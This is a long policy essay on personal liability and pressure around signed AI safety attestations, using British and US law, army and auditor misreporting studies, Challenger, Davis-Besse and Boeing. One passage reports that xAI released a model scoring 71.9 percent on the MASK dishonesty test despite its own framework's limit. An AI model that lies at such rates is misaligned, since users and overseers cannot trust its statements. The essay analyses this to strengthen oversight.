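Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes criminal liability on technology companies in a form that would also work for attestations. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure the answer is right. If the company then knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information, the named manager also commits an offence if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. She can go to prison for up to two years. She has a defence if she didn't know the company had named her.

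The named manager can be guilty without having known or suspected that the answer was false, if someone else at the company did and she was careless about preventing the lie. An AI law could treat the chief safety officer the same way if a team leader deliberately deceived a regulator. Nobody would be guilty if everyone at the company had believed the wrong answer.

The Act also makes it a crime to disobey certain Ofcom decisions on protecting children. Company officers are also guilty if they agreed to the disobedience, ignored it or allowed it through neglect. Ofcom has to issue its decision first, so an executive knows exactly what she must do before she risks prison, whereas few commitments in a safety framework are as clear.

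In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed far longer sentences in the United States. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most tasks. Executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Sanders said he modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

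These prison terms are for breaking the ban, and those in the FRONTIER Act are for defying an emergency order. Neither set is for signing a false safety report, but they would make signed safety reports more important. If an honest test result could show that a project was illegal, an executive would have a strong motive to have someone sign a milder report, and a prosecutor would want to know who signed it and what they had seen.

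### A deterrence sum

In this example, which uses invented figures, a manager wants an engineer to sign a statement she can see is false. If she refuses, she has a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million in equity, an average cost of $1 million. If she signs, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody detects the lie and, if so, a 20 percent chance that she is punished, so her overall chance of punishment is 1 percent.

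If she cares only about money and treats risks as equal to their averages, she refuses only if the expected penalty is greater than the expected cost of refusing:

0.05 × 0.20 × penalty > 0.20 × $5 million

The penalty therefore has to exceed $100 million. Few engineers could pay that, and no legislature is likely to demand it. If reviewers detect 50 percent of false statements instead of 5 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $10 million.

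| Chance of losing equity for refusing | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | $100 million |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | $10 million |
| 2% | 5% | 20% | $10 million |
| 2% | 50% | 20% | $1 million |
| 2% | 50% | 80% | $250,000 |

Protecting people who refuse is as effective here as detecting more lies. Cutting the risk of refusing from 20 percent to 2 percent also reduces the necessary penalty tenfold. The penalty in the final row is within the range of fines that British regulators have imposed.

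Many companies would choose forfeiture of equity as the penalty, since the engineer has equity to lose. But she could lose the same $5 million whether she signs a false attestation or refuses to sign, so the amount doesn't affect her choice. She will refuse only if lying is more likely to cost her the equity than refusing is. Refusing carries a 20 percent risk. If the company detects 50 percent of lies and punishes 20 percent of those it detects, lying carries a 10 percent risk, so she signs. If the company punished 80 percent of the lies it detected, lying would carry a 40 percent risk and she would refuse.

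The threat of prison deters people less than its severity suggests. A 1 percent chance of a ten-year sentence works out to an average of about five weeks in prison. That average understates the deterrent, because most people would give up a lot to avoid even a small risk of prison, but a threat this remote is easy to ignore under immediate pressure from a manager.

Real engineers also care about honesty and about the people a dangerous model could hurt, and many would refuse to sign a false statement almost regardless of the consequences for themselves. The calculation applies to the engineers who might sign. The invented developer also lets its signers list the problem as an exception in a true statement, an option the calculation leaves out. If using that option hurts an engineer less than refusing to sign would, a smaller penalty will be enough to deter a false statement.

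### Who would still want the job?

Personal liability might drive careful people out of safety work and leave the signing to people who worry less. British firms had similar fears before the regime began, but most later told the PRA that it hadn't stopped them recruiting the people they needed. Some had trouble attracting candidates from information technology and digital services, who were in high demand and unfamiliar with the rules. The PRA had no data showing whether the regime had discouraged outsiders generally.

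That exception matters because AI developers recruit from the same pool. An evaluator who dislikes the risk can probably move to a product team without a cut in pay. Even if severe penalties require recklessness or knowledge, an honest person still has reason to fear an investigation that lasts for years before it clears her. A scheme therefore needs quick decisions and paid legal advice for signers as well as a fair standard.

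Fear can also produce paperwork that protects the signer but informs nobody. It may even reduce useful documentation. If an engineer is liable only for what she knows, a colleague who finds a problem may protect her by not telling her, or by telling her only in conversation, so that there is no record. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures.

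Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation can reduce a developer's liability, and cite work with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. This is convincing for records that show care. But a log of a failed test that everyone ignored increases liability, and people are tempted not to create such records. The company can reduce this temptation by promising that an exception listed in a statement will never count against the person who listed it, but that hiding one always will.

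The opposite worry is that insurance and company indemnities will leave signers with too little to fear. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith. Insurance for directors and officers typically excludes deliberate fraud, but often only after a court makes a final finding of fraud, so an executive who settles may stay covered. If an employer repaid 90 percent of a fine, the necessary penalty in the deterrence calculation would rise from $10 million back to $100 million, cancelling the whole benefit of better detection.

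Britain prohibits financial firms from paying an employee's FCA fine or insuring her against it, though insurance may still cover her legal costs. An AI law should make the same distinction, because a signer who can't afford a lawyer may be too frightened to sign even true statements. An employer could still make up for the fine by giving her a large bonus the following year. Dismissal, a professional ban and prison are harder to compensate for, which is one argument for not relying on fines alone.

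### Terms for the invented developer

With no statute to help it, the invented developer can use only employment and pay. It adds these terms to each signer's contract:

- A signer who made the listed inquiries and was wrong loses nothing.
- A signer who skipped an inquiry she claimed to have made, or who knew or strongly suspected that the statement was false, loses her job and all her unvested shares.
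- A signer who was merely careless stops signing until she has been through training, and keeps her shares.
- A signer who corrects her own honest mistake faces no penalty, however late she finds it.
- The chief executive loses her bonus for a release if any statement behind it was materially false and she didn't tell the board within two days of finding out.

The company has to show that its accusation is more likely true than not. A committee of directors who hold no shares in the company decides the case, because anyone with a stake in the release might want to excuse a lie that helped it or punish a refusal that delayed it.

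Staff may still distrust a contract that lets their employer cancel shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI removed the terms after press reports and said it had never used them. The invented developer therefore cancels only unvested shares, and only for false statements. It states in the same clause that it can't take shares from anyone for declining to sign.

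The company's own incentives are harder to fix by contract. It has promised to punish false signatures, but it would often profit from not looking for them. An undiscovered false statement may let it release a model earlier and bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, whereas exposing the signer would embarrass it and might attract the attorney general's attention.

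## Why people sign statements that are untrue

A company that would profit from a false statement seldom has to ask its staff to sign one. They may do so because they are short of time, because all their colleagues have signed, or because an honest answer would delay a release. The best evidence on these pressures comes from American army officers and accountants. Both groups sign statements far more often than an evaluator at an AI developer would, which limits how far the evidence applies here.

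### More requirements than time

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) uses a 2002 study at the US Army War College to explain why officers certify training that never took place. The study found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. Commanders could seldom admit the shortfall. In 2012, army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

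Wong and Gerras, two retired officers who taught at the War College, spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many described how they got around requirements. A captain recalled that squads of nine would choose their smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit met its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and saying "Don't touch girls." Officers also had to sign that a superior had counselled them every quarter. Wong and Gerras write that this counselling is extremely rare, and that people make up the dates, avoiding weekends.

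Auditors face similar time pressure because their firms budget a fixed number of hours for each audit. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that auditors cut corners much more often as their budgets became nearly impossible to meet. A moderately tight schedule may therefore do little harm, but cutting a few more days from it could do a lot.

Suppose the invented developer has five evaluators with 15 working days each before the launch, 75 in total, but the tests in its framework need 87 days. This is about the same overload as the army's, and somebody has to drop 12 days of testing. If a manager chooses which tests to drop and the statements list them as exceptions, everyone can sign truthfully. But if management expects 40 statements without exceptions, each evaluator will privately decide which of her tests to shorten.

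Those private decisions would vary between people. Some of the officers thought it acceptable not to report a soldier who had fired a weapon by accident, if nobody was hurt and the unit dealt with it. Others, particularly in combat units, considered an accidental firing a serious breach that a leader had to report. Similarly, an evaluator may skip a test she considers trivial when it is the one her chief executive cares about most.

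### Signatures that have become routine

The officers rarely thought of themselves as liars. Many first insisted that they had never given a false report, but usually gave examples of doing so after about 20 minutes. Wong and Gerras attribute this to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that didn't happen, but after dozens of such forms he no longer does. Phrases like "checking the box" contribute to this, as does distance from the person receiving the report. Most officers would hate to tell a superior in person that their unit had finished its training when it hadn't, but would find it easier to tick a box saying so.

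The people who received the reports often knew they were inaccurate. Staff officers at the Pentagon said nobody trusted the compliance data, and one admitted that he used to submit such data himself. When the first reader knows the figures are wrong, the signer can tell himself that he hasn't deceived anyone. The harm comes later, when the figures reach someone who believes them. At an AI developer, that person could be a director or the state's attorney general.

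Officers took more care when they knew what a report was for. One said that reports of enemy contact and requests to evacuate casualties were prompt and accurate for this reason. This is encouraging for an AI developer, whose staff would sign fewer statements about more serious matters. But tedious paperwork can undermine even important statements. Another officer said that people did not report enemy contact, because every report also required a slide presentation that they considered useless.

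These conversations show that false reporting existed at several ranks and in several places, and how people justified it to themselves. They can't show how common it is, because Wong and Gerras give no counts and don't claim that their officers were a representative sample. A 1970 War College study had already described inaccurate reporting as rampant.

### What auditors admit

Surveys of auditors provide the numbers that the army study lacks. Audit staff follow a written programme and sign each step when they have done it. Researchers call it "premature sign-off" when someone signs for a step without finishing the work or noting the omission. An evaluator who signed for a safety test she had only partly run would be doing something similar.

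For *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (2003), Pierce and Sweeney sent questionnaires to all 316 second- and third-year trainees at four of the five largest accounting firms in Ireland. The trainees could reply anonymously and directly to the researchers, and 130 did. Of these, 24 percent said they signed off audit steps prematurely at least sometimes, 48 percent said they did so rarely, and 28 percent said never. Asked about auditors in general, 60 percent said premature sign-off happened at least sometimes.

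Many also admitted to shortcuts that would leave a signed statement literally true. For example, 43 percent at least sometimes accepted weak explanations from clients, and 36 percent chose samples that avoided troublesome items. An evaluator could similarly test a model with the requests its filter handles best.

Rates vary widely between countries. Pierce and Sweeney cite surveys using the same question in which 75 percent of American auditors and 92 percent of French auditors said they had never signed off prematurely. In the earlier *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (1991), Raghunathan concluded from a survey of large American firms that the practice was "not uncommon" but apparently not frequent. The Irish figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate at an AI developer, but it shows that the rate can be high among trained professionals who know that others will rely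 on their work.

The Irish figure is uncertain because 186 people didn't reply. If none of them signed prematurely, the true share would be about 10 percent, and if all of them did, about 69 percent. Pierce and Sweeney found no sign that those who replied were unusual, so the true share is probably far from both extremes. People also tend to understate their own misconduct, which may explain part of the gap between 24 and 60 percent. But the higher figure doesn't mean that most auditors sign prematurely, because many respondents could have been thinking of the same few colleagues.

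The wording of a question can also affect how people answer it. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* (2021) reports a survey of 145 British auditors, from trainees to partners. They gave no clear answer when asked whether auditors sign steps off prematurely, but on the whole they denied that auditors would declare a step done when it wasn't, which is nearly the same act described more bluntly. Experienced auditors were more inclined than trainees to think that this happened, and the paper's interpretation is that they suspected the trainees.

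Lack of time is only part of the explanation. The share of auditors who at least sometimes reduced the quality of their work to meet a tight budget fell from 36 percent in an earlier Irish survey to 19 percent in Pierce and Sweeney's, but premature sign-off overall hardly changed. *Perceived Adverse Consequences of Quality Threatening Behaviour in Audit Firms*, based on interviews with 25 Irish audit seniors, suggests another reason. The seniors saw few consequences for themselves or their firms, partly because such behaviour is hard to detect, and believed that conscientious colleagues never did it where it mattered.

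More documentation doesn't reliably prevent premature sign-off. Auditors in the Irish survey thought it was most common in the review of clients' internal controls, which was also the most heavily documented part of the audit. Within that area, auditors who saw more documentation reported slightly less premature sign-off, but the relationship was weak.

### Colleagues who all sign

New staff learn quickly what others consider normal. One captain told Wong and Gerras that when he first took over a platoon, he found his sergeant printing training certificates with soldiers' names on them. When he asked what the sergeant was doing, the sergeant replied, "Mandatory training!" In Ireland, trainees with little more than a year's experience reported about as much premature sign-off as those a year ahead of them. *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), a British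 study of newly qualified accountants, found more irregular auditing among those who thought their firm's culture accepted shortcuts.

Auditors can also keep signing untrue statements because they believe others do it more often than they do themselves. Pierce and Sweeney suggest that this belief may make them feel pressure to join in. If the belief is wrong, they could all be trying to keep up with colleagues who are more honest than they seem.

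Honest signers look bad when everyone else reports perfect results. One army officer gave the example of a commander who truthfully reports that 85 percent of his soldiers have finished a course while every other commander claims 100 percent. The honest commander looks like the only bad leader, even if his unit has done as much training as the others. The army was shrinking at the time, so officers were also competing to keep their jobs.

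At the invented developer, an engineer who reports one exception could look careless beside 13 colleagues who report none. The company can reduce the pressure to leave it out by collecting every owner's statement before sharing any of them with the other owners. The chief safety officer could also publish a few exceptions from the previous release, including one of her own.

### Ambiguous terms read generously

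People who want to sign a statement can often find a reading that makes it true. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes confusion inside Anthropic over what its "ASL-3" security standard required. Some people believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the model's weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considered the stricter reading unrealistic to meet in the time available, and thought Anthropic probably met the looser one even without some of the measures it had built. An employee could therefore have sincerely signed "we meet the ASL-3 standard" when a colleague who read the standard differently thought the statement was wrong.

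xAI found a generous reading of a limit that looked precise. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A signed statement that gave the score and the claimed exemption would have let readers judge the argument for themselves. "We complied with our framework" would have hidden it.

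Ambiguous evidence leaves signers as open to pressure as ambiguous wording does. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Two honest evaluators could then sign opposite opinions, and an approaching launch might influence which opinion each formed. Neither would be lying, so a penalty for false statements would not deter them.

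### Pay and equity

The deterrence calculation assumed that an engineer weighs the money she could lose, but evidence from accountants on the influence of money is less clear. *Underreporting and premature sign-off in public accounting* found that those who saw a greater chance of reward were more likely to understate their hours, which makes an auditor look efficient. It found no significant link between the prospect of reward and premature sign-off. Accountants may see a false sign-off as a more serious wrong and be less willing to commit it for money. This result is reassuring, but the rewards at an accounting firm are much smaller than a stake in a leading AI developer.

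Credit for progress can bias an assessment even where no bonus depends on it. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that American units' ratings of the foreign forces they were training dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave. At an AI developer, a manager whose performance review depends on improving safeguards has a similar reason to rate them as poor in January and good in June. Karnofsky hopes that performance reviews will reflect whether Anthropic's staff meet its published safety goals. This should encourage staff to do the work, but it would also give them a reason to say the work is finished when it isn't.

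OpenAI's former exit terms are the best-documented case of equity being used as pressure. Under them, OpenAI threatened to take vested equity from departing employees who wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that millions of dollars were at stake. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat. It apologised for the wording and released former employees from the promise, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

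The terms applied to people who were leaving and had nothing to do with safety tests, so they are not evidence that anyone signed a false statement about a model. But an employee who knew of them had reason to think the company might use her shares against her if she caused trouble, and that threat could discourage her even if the company never carried it out.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also alleged that GPT-4 was deployed prematurely in India "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". Their letter does not name the procedures or the people who approved the deployment, so it is unclear from the letter whether anyone made a false attestation.

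### Being the one who delays the release

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine the company's newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested its models thoroughly.

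Both reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that anyone attested to a test that didn't take place. A short test of the final model may be enough if staff have already tested a similar version and the results were far from the danger threshold. But having less time makes it harder to repeat a test that went wrong. An evaluator who finds a problem on the last day has to choose between delaying everyone and deciding that it was probably a fault in the test.

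Consequences for the company add to the pressure on the individual. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to find that models were below the dangerous-capability thresholds that would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. He thought that doing so could cause the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause alone, and Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk reports easier to write.

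He is probably right about honesty, but the company gave up a lot for it. If a bad result no longer forces anyone to act, an evaluator can report it without fear, but management can also release the model anyway. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's old requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone, which suggests imposing them on every developer. A common rule would remove the fear of falling behind competitors, but an evaluator would still fear being the person whose result stopped the launch.

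British auditors pointed to a more modest remedy, agreeing that deadlines set without consulting them were unattainable and that they could meet deadlines ethically when senior auditors and managers coordinated the work. The invented developer could ask its evaluators how long the tests will take before it announces a launch date. It could also reserve several days for repeating tests, so that an evaluator who needs one of those days doesn't delay the launch.

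### Signs of an empty signature

A reviewer can often suspect an empty signature from the forms alone. Each of the signs below can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is complete and lists no exceptions | Signers thought that exceptions were unwelcome | The team fixed every problem before signing |
| One person signed a dozen statements within minutes | She didn't read them | She had read the drafts and signed them all in one sitting |
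| The statement is dated before the work ended | She signed for what she expected to happen | The later work was an extra run that the statement doesn't cover |
| Several signers used identical wording | They copied one another | The company's lawyers supplied the text |
| The text matches the last release, including an old build number | She pasted it without checking | She reused an accurate description and missed one number |
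| The result is just inside the limit | She repeated or rescored the test until it passed | Engineers improved the safeguards until they met the limit, as intended |

A reviewer can conclude little from one set of returns that reports no exceptions. But a developer with a 45 percent chance of keeping all 40 commitments in one release, as in the earlier example, has only about a 2 percent chance of keeping them all in five releases in a row. After five such sets of returns, a reviewer should ask why nobody has reported an exception.

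Frontline staff may be reluctant to report problems in their own area. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Manufacturers Fail to Meet On-Time Audit Completion* describes data from a company that sells factory inspection software. Frontline staff found nothing wrong in 84 percent of their inspections, while upper-level managers found nothing wrong in roughly half of theirs. Managers may also inspect different things or visit when they already suspect trouble, which could explain some of the difference.

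Some signs that a statement is empty are much stronger than others. Suppose that 10 percent of statements are empty, and that people sign 60 percent of empty statements and 30 percent of honest ones in batches. Only 18 percent of the statements signed in batches would then be empty, so accusing their signers would usually be a mistake. If 20 percent of empty statements but only 1 percent of honest ones are dated before the work ended, 69 percent of those early-dated statements would be empty. These rates are invented, but a reviewer could estimate real ones by checking a random sample of statements against the logs.

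A scheme's deadlines can also make people sign too early. One army brigade had to submit its weekly report on Friday, so its battalions reported on Thursday and their companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that hadn't happened yet. The invented developer's chain of signatures has the same flaw, because owners must sign seven days before the launch, even if a test is due to finish two days later. The developer changes the form so that an owner can sign for the completed tests, list the unfinished one as an exception with its expected end date, and sign a second statement when the result is in.

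## When a superior orders or overrides a signature

Tight schedules and compliant colleagues can lead to untrue statements without anyone giving an order, but sometimes a superior intervenes. Suppose the engineer at the invented developer repeats the test for commitment 17 a few days before the launch and counts 14 useful answers, above the limit of 12. She intends to report the failure. The head of product wants to launch anyway and could do five things about the engineer's statement.

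| What the superior does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the signature | "Three of those were borderline. Write 11 and sign." | The statement is false and has the engineer's name on it |
| Orders the breach | "There's no time to fix the filter. We launch with this one." | The engineer can report the breach truthfully but can't prevent it |
| Replaces the signer | She gives the form to a colleague who is willing to write 11 | The file contains a signature and no trace of the refusal |
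| Withholds information | She doesn't tell the chief safety officer about the failed run | The chief safety officer signs something false in good faith |
| Changes the rule | She has the limit raised from 12 to 15 | The statement is true, but the safeguards are no better |

The engineer has to choose between lying and disobeying only if she is ordered to sign. If the head of product instead raises the limit or withholds information from the chief safety officer, everyone who signs can be honest, so penalties for false signatures won't deter the head of product.

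### Experiments with a dishonest boss

In *The Impact of Authority on Reporting Behavior, Rationalization and Affect*, Mayhew and Murphy (2014) used a laboratory experiment to test what happens when a boss tells people to misreport. Participants reported their own performance and could earn more by exaggerating it. More of them exaggerated when a "boss" instructed them to. Those who did so on instruction justified it mainly by holding the boss responsible, and felt less bad than those who exaggerated on their own initiative. The WorldCom fraud partly prompted the study. WorldCom's finance chief testified that his chief executive had told him "we have to hit the numbers".

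Rafinda, Suroso and Gal (2020), in *Predictive Power of Situational Factor and Individual Factor on Misreporting Behaviour*, adapted the experiment for 64 accounting students in Indonesia, who marked their own quizzes and claimed their own pay. Students whom the experimenters asked to misreport overclaimed by an average of 15,000 rupiah, or about a dollar, compared with 117 rupiah for the others. Among those asked to misreport, students told that their names and claims would be disclosed overclaimed even more than those promised privacy. This result is discouraging for a scheme that relies on named signatures, but the groups had only 13 to 18 students each, and one of the paper's counts is inconsistent with its averages.

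Experienced professionals also yield to pressure from superiors. In *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility* (Davis, DeZoort and Kopp, 2006), 77 management accountants recommended a budget while an immediate superior pressed them to pad it, against explicit company policy. Almost half padded it. Most participants considered padding unfair, unjust or contrary to their duties, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the result. Those who padded the budget felt less responsible for it than those who refused.

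A polite request from a superior may be enough to sway a subordinate's decision. *The effect of CEO social influence pressure on CFO financial reporting decisions* (Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2014) describes an experiment with 69 finance chiefs of public companies. The finance chiefs first decided on an adjustment to the value of the company's stock. The chief executive wanted a different figure to meet an earnings target, and either requested it, ordered it or applied no pressure. Requests and orders both made the finance chiefs more willing to revise their figure, with no significant difference between the two. Yet those who received a request reported feeling no more pressure than those who received neither.

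If an AI developer's rules only ban ordering people to sign, they would not cover a chief executive who asks, "Could you take another look at those three answers?" An annual survey about pressure might not detect her request either, since an engineer who complied may not remember feeling pressured. Bishop and colleagues also found that finance chiefs with more accounting experience were less likely to change their figures, which is a reason to give the most sensitive commitments to senior evaluators.

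All four experiments were exercises in which nobody risked prosecution or their career. The risk of prosecution might make real signers more stubborn, but the risk to their careers might make them less stubborn.

### Why finance chiefs join in

Evidence from real frauds also suggests that pressure from superiors matters more than greed. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) compared American companies whose serious accounting manipulations came to light between 1982 and 2005 with similar companies that had no known manipulation. They wanted to see whether finance chiefs had joined in for the money or because the chief executive pressed them.

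Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies did not stand to gain significantly more from a higher share price, as measured by their equity incentives, than finance chiefs elsewhere. This suggests that money was not their main reason for taking part. The chief executives at these companies had stronger equity incentives and more power than chief executives elsewhere. The enforcement documents were also more likely to say that the chief executive had orchestrated the scheme than that the finance chief had.

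The manipulating companies had also replaced their finance chiefs unusually often in the three years before the manipulation. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that finance chiefs could lose their jobs for refusing the chief executive. If so, some companies replaced the signer well before there were any false accounts to sign. But finance chiefs also leave troubled companies, which have more reason to manipulate their accounts, so the turnover alone doesn't prove that anyone was dismissed for refusing.

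The study assumes that the finance chiefs knew of the manipulation, and some of the comparison companies may have had undetected frauds. Neither problem obviously produces the pattern the study found.

A head of evaluations at an AI developer has a similar job to a finance chief. She is the person best able to recognise a false report, and she usually works for someone with a larger stake in the release. Giving her less equity might do little good if the chief executive can still replace her. Feng and colleagues suggest that boards or audit committees take a larger part in hiring, assessing and keeping finance chiefs.

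### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had certified in writing that they were ready to fly.

That certificate already understated the danger, because Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, had signed it on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived it for six flights in a row. According to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

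On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past some seals on that flight. In a telephone conference that evening, the engineers and their vice-president, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

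Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then said a management decision was needed and told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision among themselves. Kilminster returned to the call, read out reasons for launching, and gave Thiokol's recommendation to launch.

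Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) recounts that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, declined to sign it and his supervisor signed instead. It is unclear whether the procedure gave McDonald any power to refuse. Mulloy testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Either way, the signed recommendation NASA received did not show McDonald's refusal. An AI developer's attestations could hide a refusal in the same way if managers can get someone else to sign.

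The engineers' objections weren't passed up with the recommendation either. William Lucas, who headed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at about five the next morning that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather but that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. The commission concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. Officials have an interest in saying after a disaster that they would have objected, but the commission's detailed account of who knew what doesn't depend on their good intentions.

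Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Thiokol's managers could have written, "Our engineers advise against launching below 53°F. We have decided to recommend the launch for the following reasons." NASA could then have asked to speak to the engineers. Managers at the invented developer must pass on exceptions word for word, but they are just as free to decide against them.

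Lund's explanation for changing his mind is just as relevant to safety testing. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, the managers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. A manager could put the engineer responsible for commitment 17 in the same position by asking her to prove that the 14 useful answers would help someone make a weapon, which she could hardly ever do. Under the scheme, a missing signature therefore has to block the release, so that the people who want to launch must make the case for it.

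### Davis-Besse

After a disaster, investigators may pursue the people closest to the facts rather than those who set the priorities. By early 2002, acid leaking from the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. A few months earlier, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it run the reactor past the date by which the regulator wanted an inspection. It did so partly by describing its past inspections of the lid.

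Those descriptions were misleading, because deposits of boric acid had prevented inspectors from seeing parts of the lid. In 2006 a federal grand jury charged two former employees, the engineering manager David Geisen and the systems engineer Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor, Rodney Cook, over the statements. Prosecutors charged nobody more senior than Geisen. Juries acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko, who received probation and small fines. Geisen also spent several months confined to his home. FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

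Siemaszko's defenders said that he had pressed for a more thorough cleaning of the lid and that the company had made him a scapegoat. The jury evidently didn't regard this as an excuse for what he told the regulator. He had little reason under the law to expect otherwise, because an employee who is right about what the company should have done can still be guilty of helping to misrepresent what it did.

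Geisen's case shows how hard it is to establish what one person in a chain of approvals knew. After his conviction, a panel of the regulator's licensing board overturned the agency's order banning him from nuclear work because it found insufficient proof that he had known the statements were false. An appeals court nevertheless upheld the conviction. Both bodies were examining letters that many people had contributed to. If each contributor had signed separately for the part he knew, with any objection attached, there would have been less dispute about what Geisen knew.

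An evaluator at an AI developer who writes a paragraph for a report to a regulator faces the same risk. She should keep a copy of her original paragraph, because a superior may shorten it.

### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying that designs meet its safety rules. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll but act on the FAA's behalf when they approve a document. They are among the closest existing equivalents to employees of an AI developer who attest to the safety of its products.

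In 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised employees, who had formal authority to withhold approval. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX. The survey shows that many of these employees felt their employer could punish them for withholding approval, but it doesn't show that pressure caused the flaws behind the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

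Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with an employee's work for the regulator, the FAA, and supervisors who do so risk civil penalties. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening the employee to influence her improperly, and giving her other duties that conflict with her FAA work. The ban on conflicting duties is the more inventive part, because a manager can undermine a signer without berating or threatening her, by making her responsible for both the schedule and the safety approval.

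The law targets superiors who apply pressure, which laws on false statements seldom do, but it hasn't completely solved the problem. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

An AI law could copy the ban on interference, but the signer's position would be harder to copy. A Boeing engineer who resists her manager is exercising the regulator's authority and can take the dispute to the FAA, while a safety evaluator at an AI developer represents only her employer.

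### Who can override an objection at an AI developer?

The leading developers' frameworks generally leave the final decision to senior executives, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept any remaining risk, although the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic's staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report was about the officer's own conduct. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal governance councils were responsible for approving response plans.

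None of these arrangements gives an individual evaluator a veto, with good reason, because an evaluator can make a mistake or apply too strict a standard, and a company has to be able to resolve disagreements. But these frameworks also don't require an executive who overrules an evaluator to sign a statement of the evaluator's objection and the reasons for going ahead with the release.

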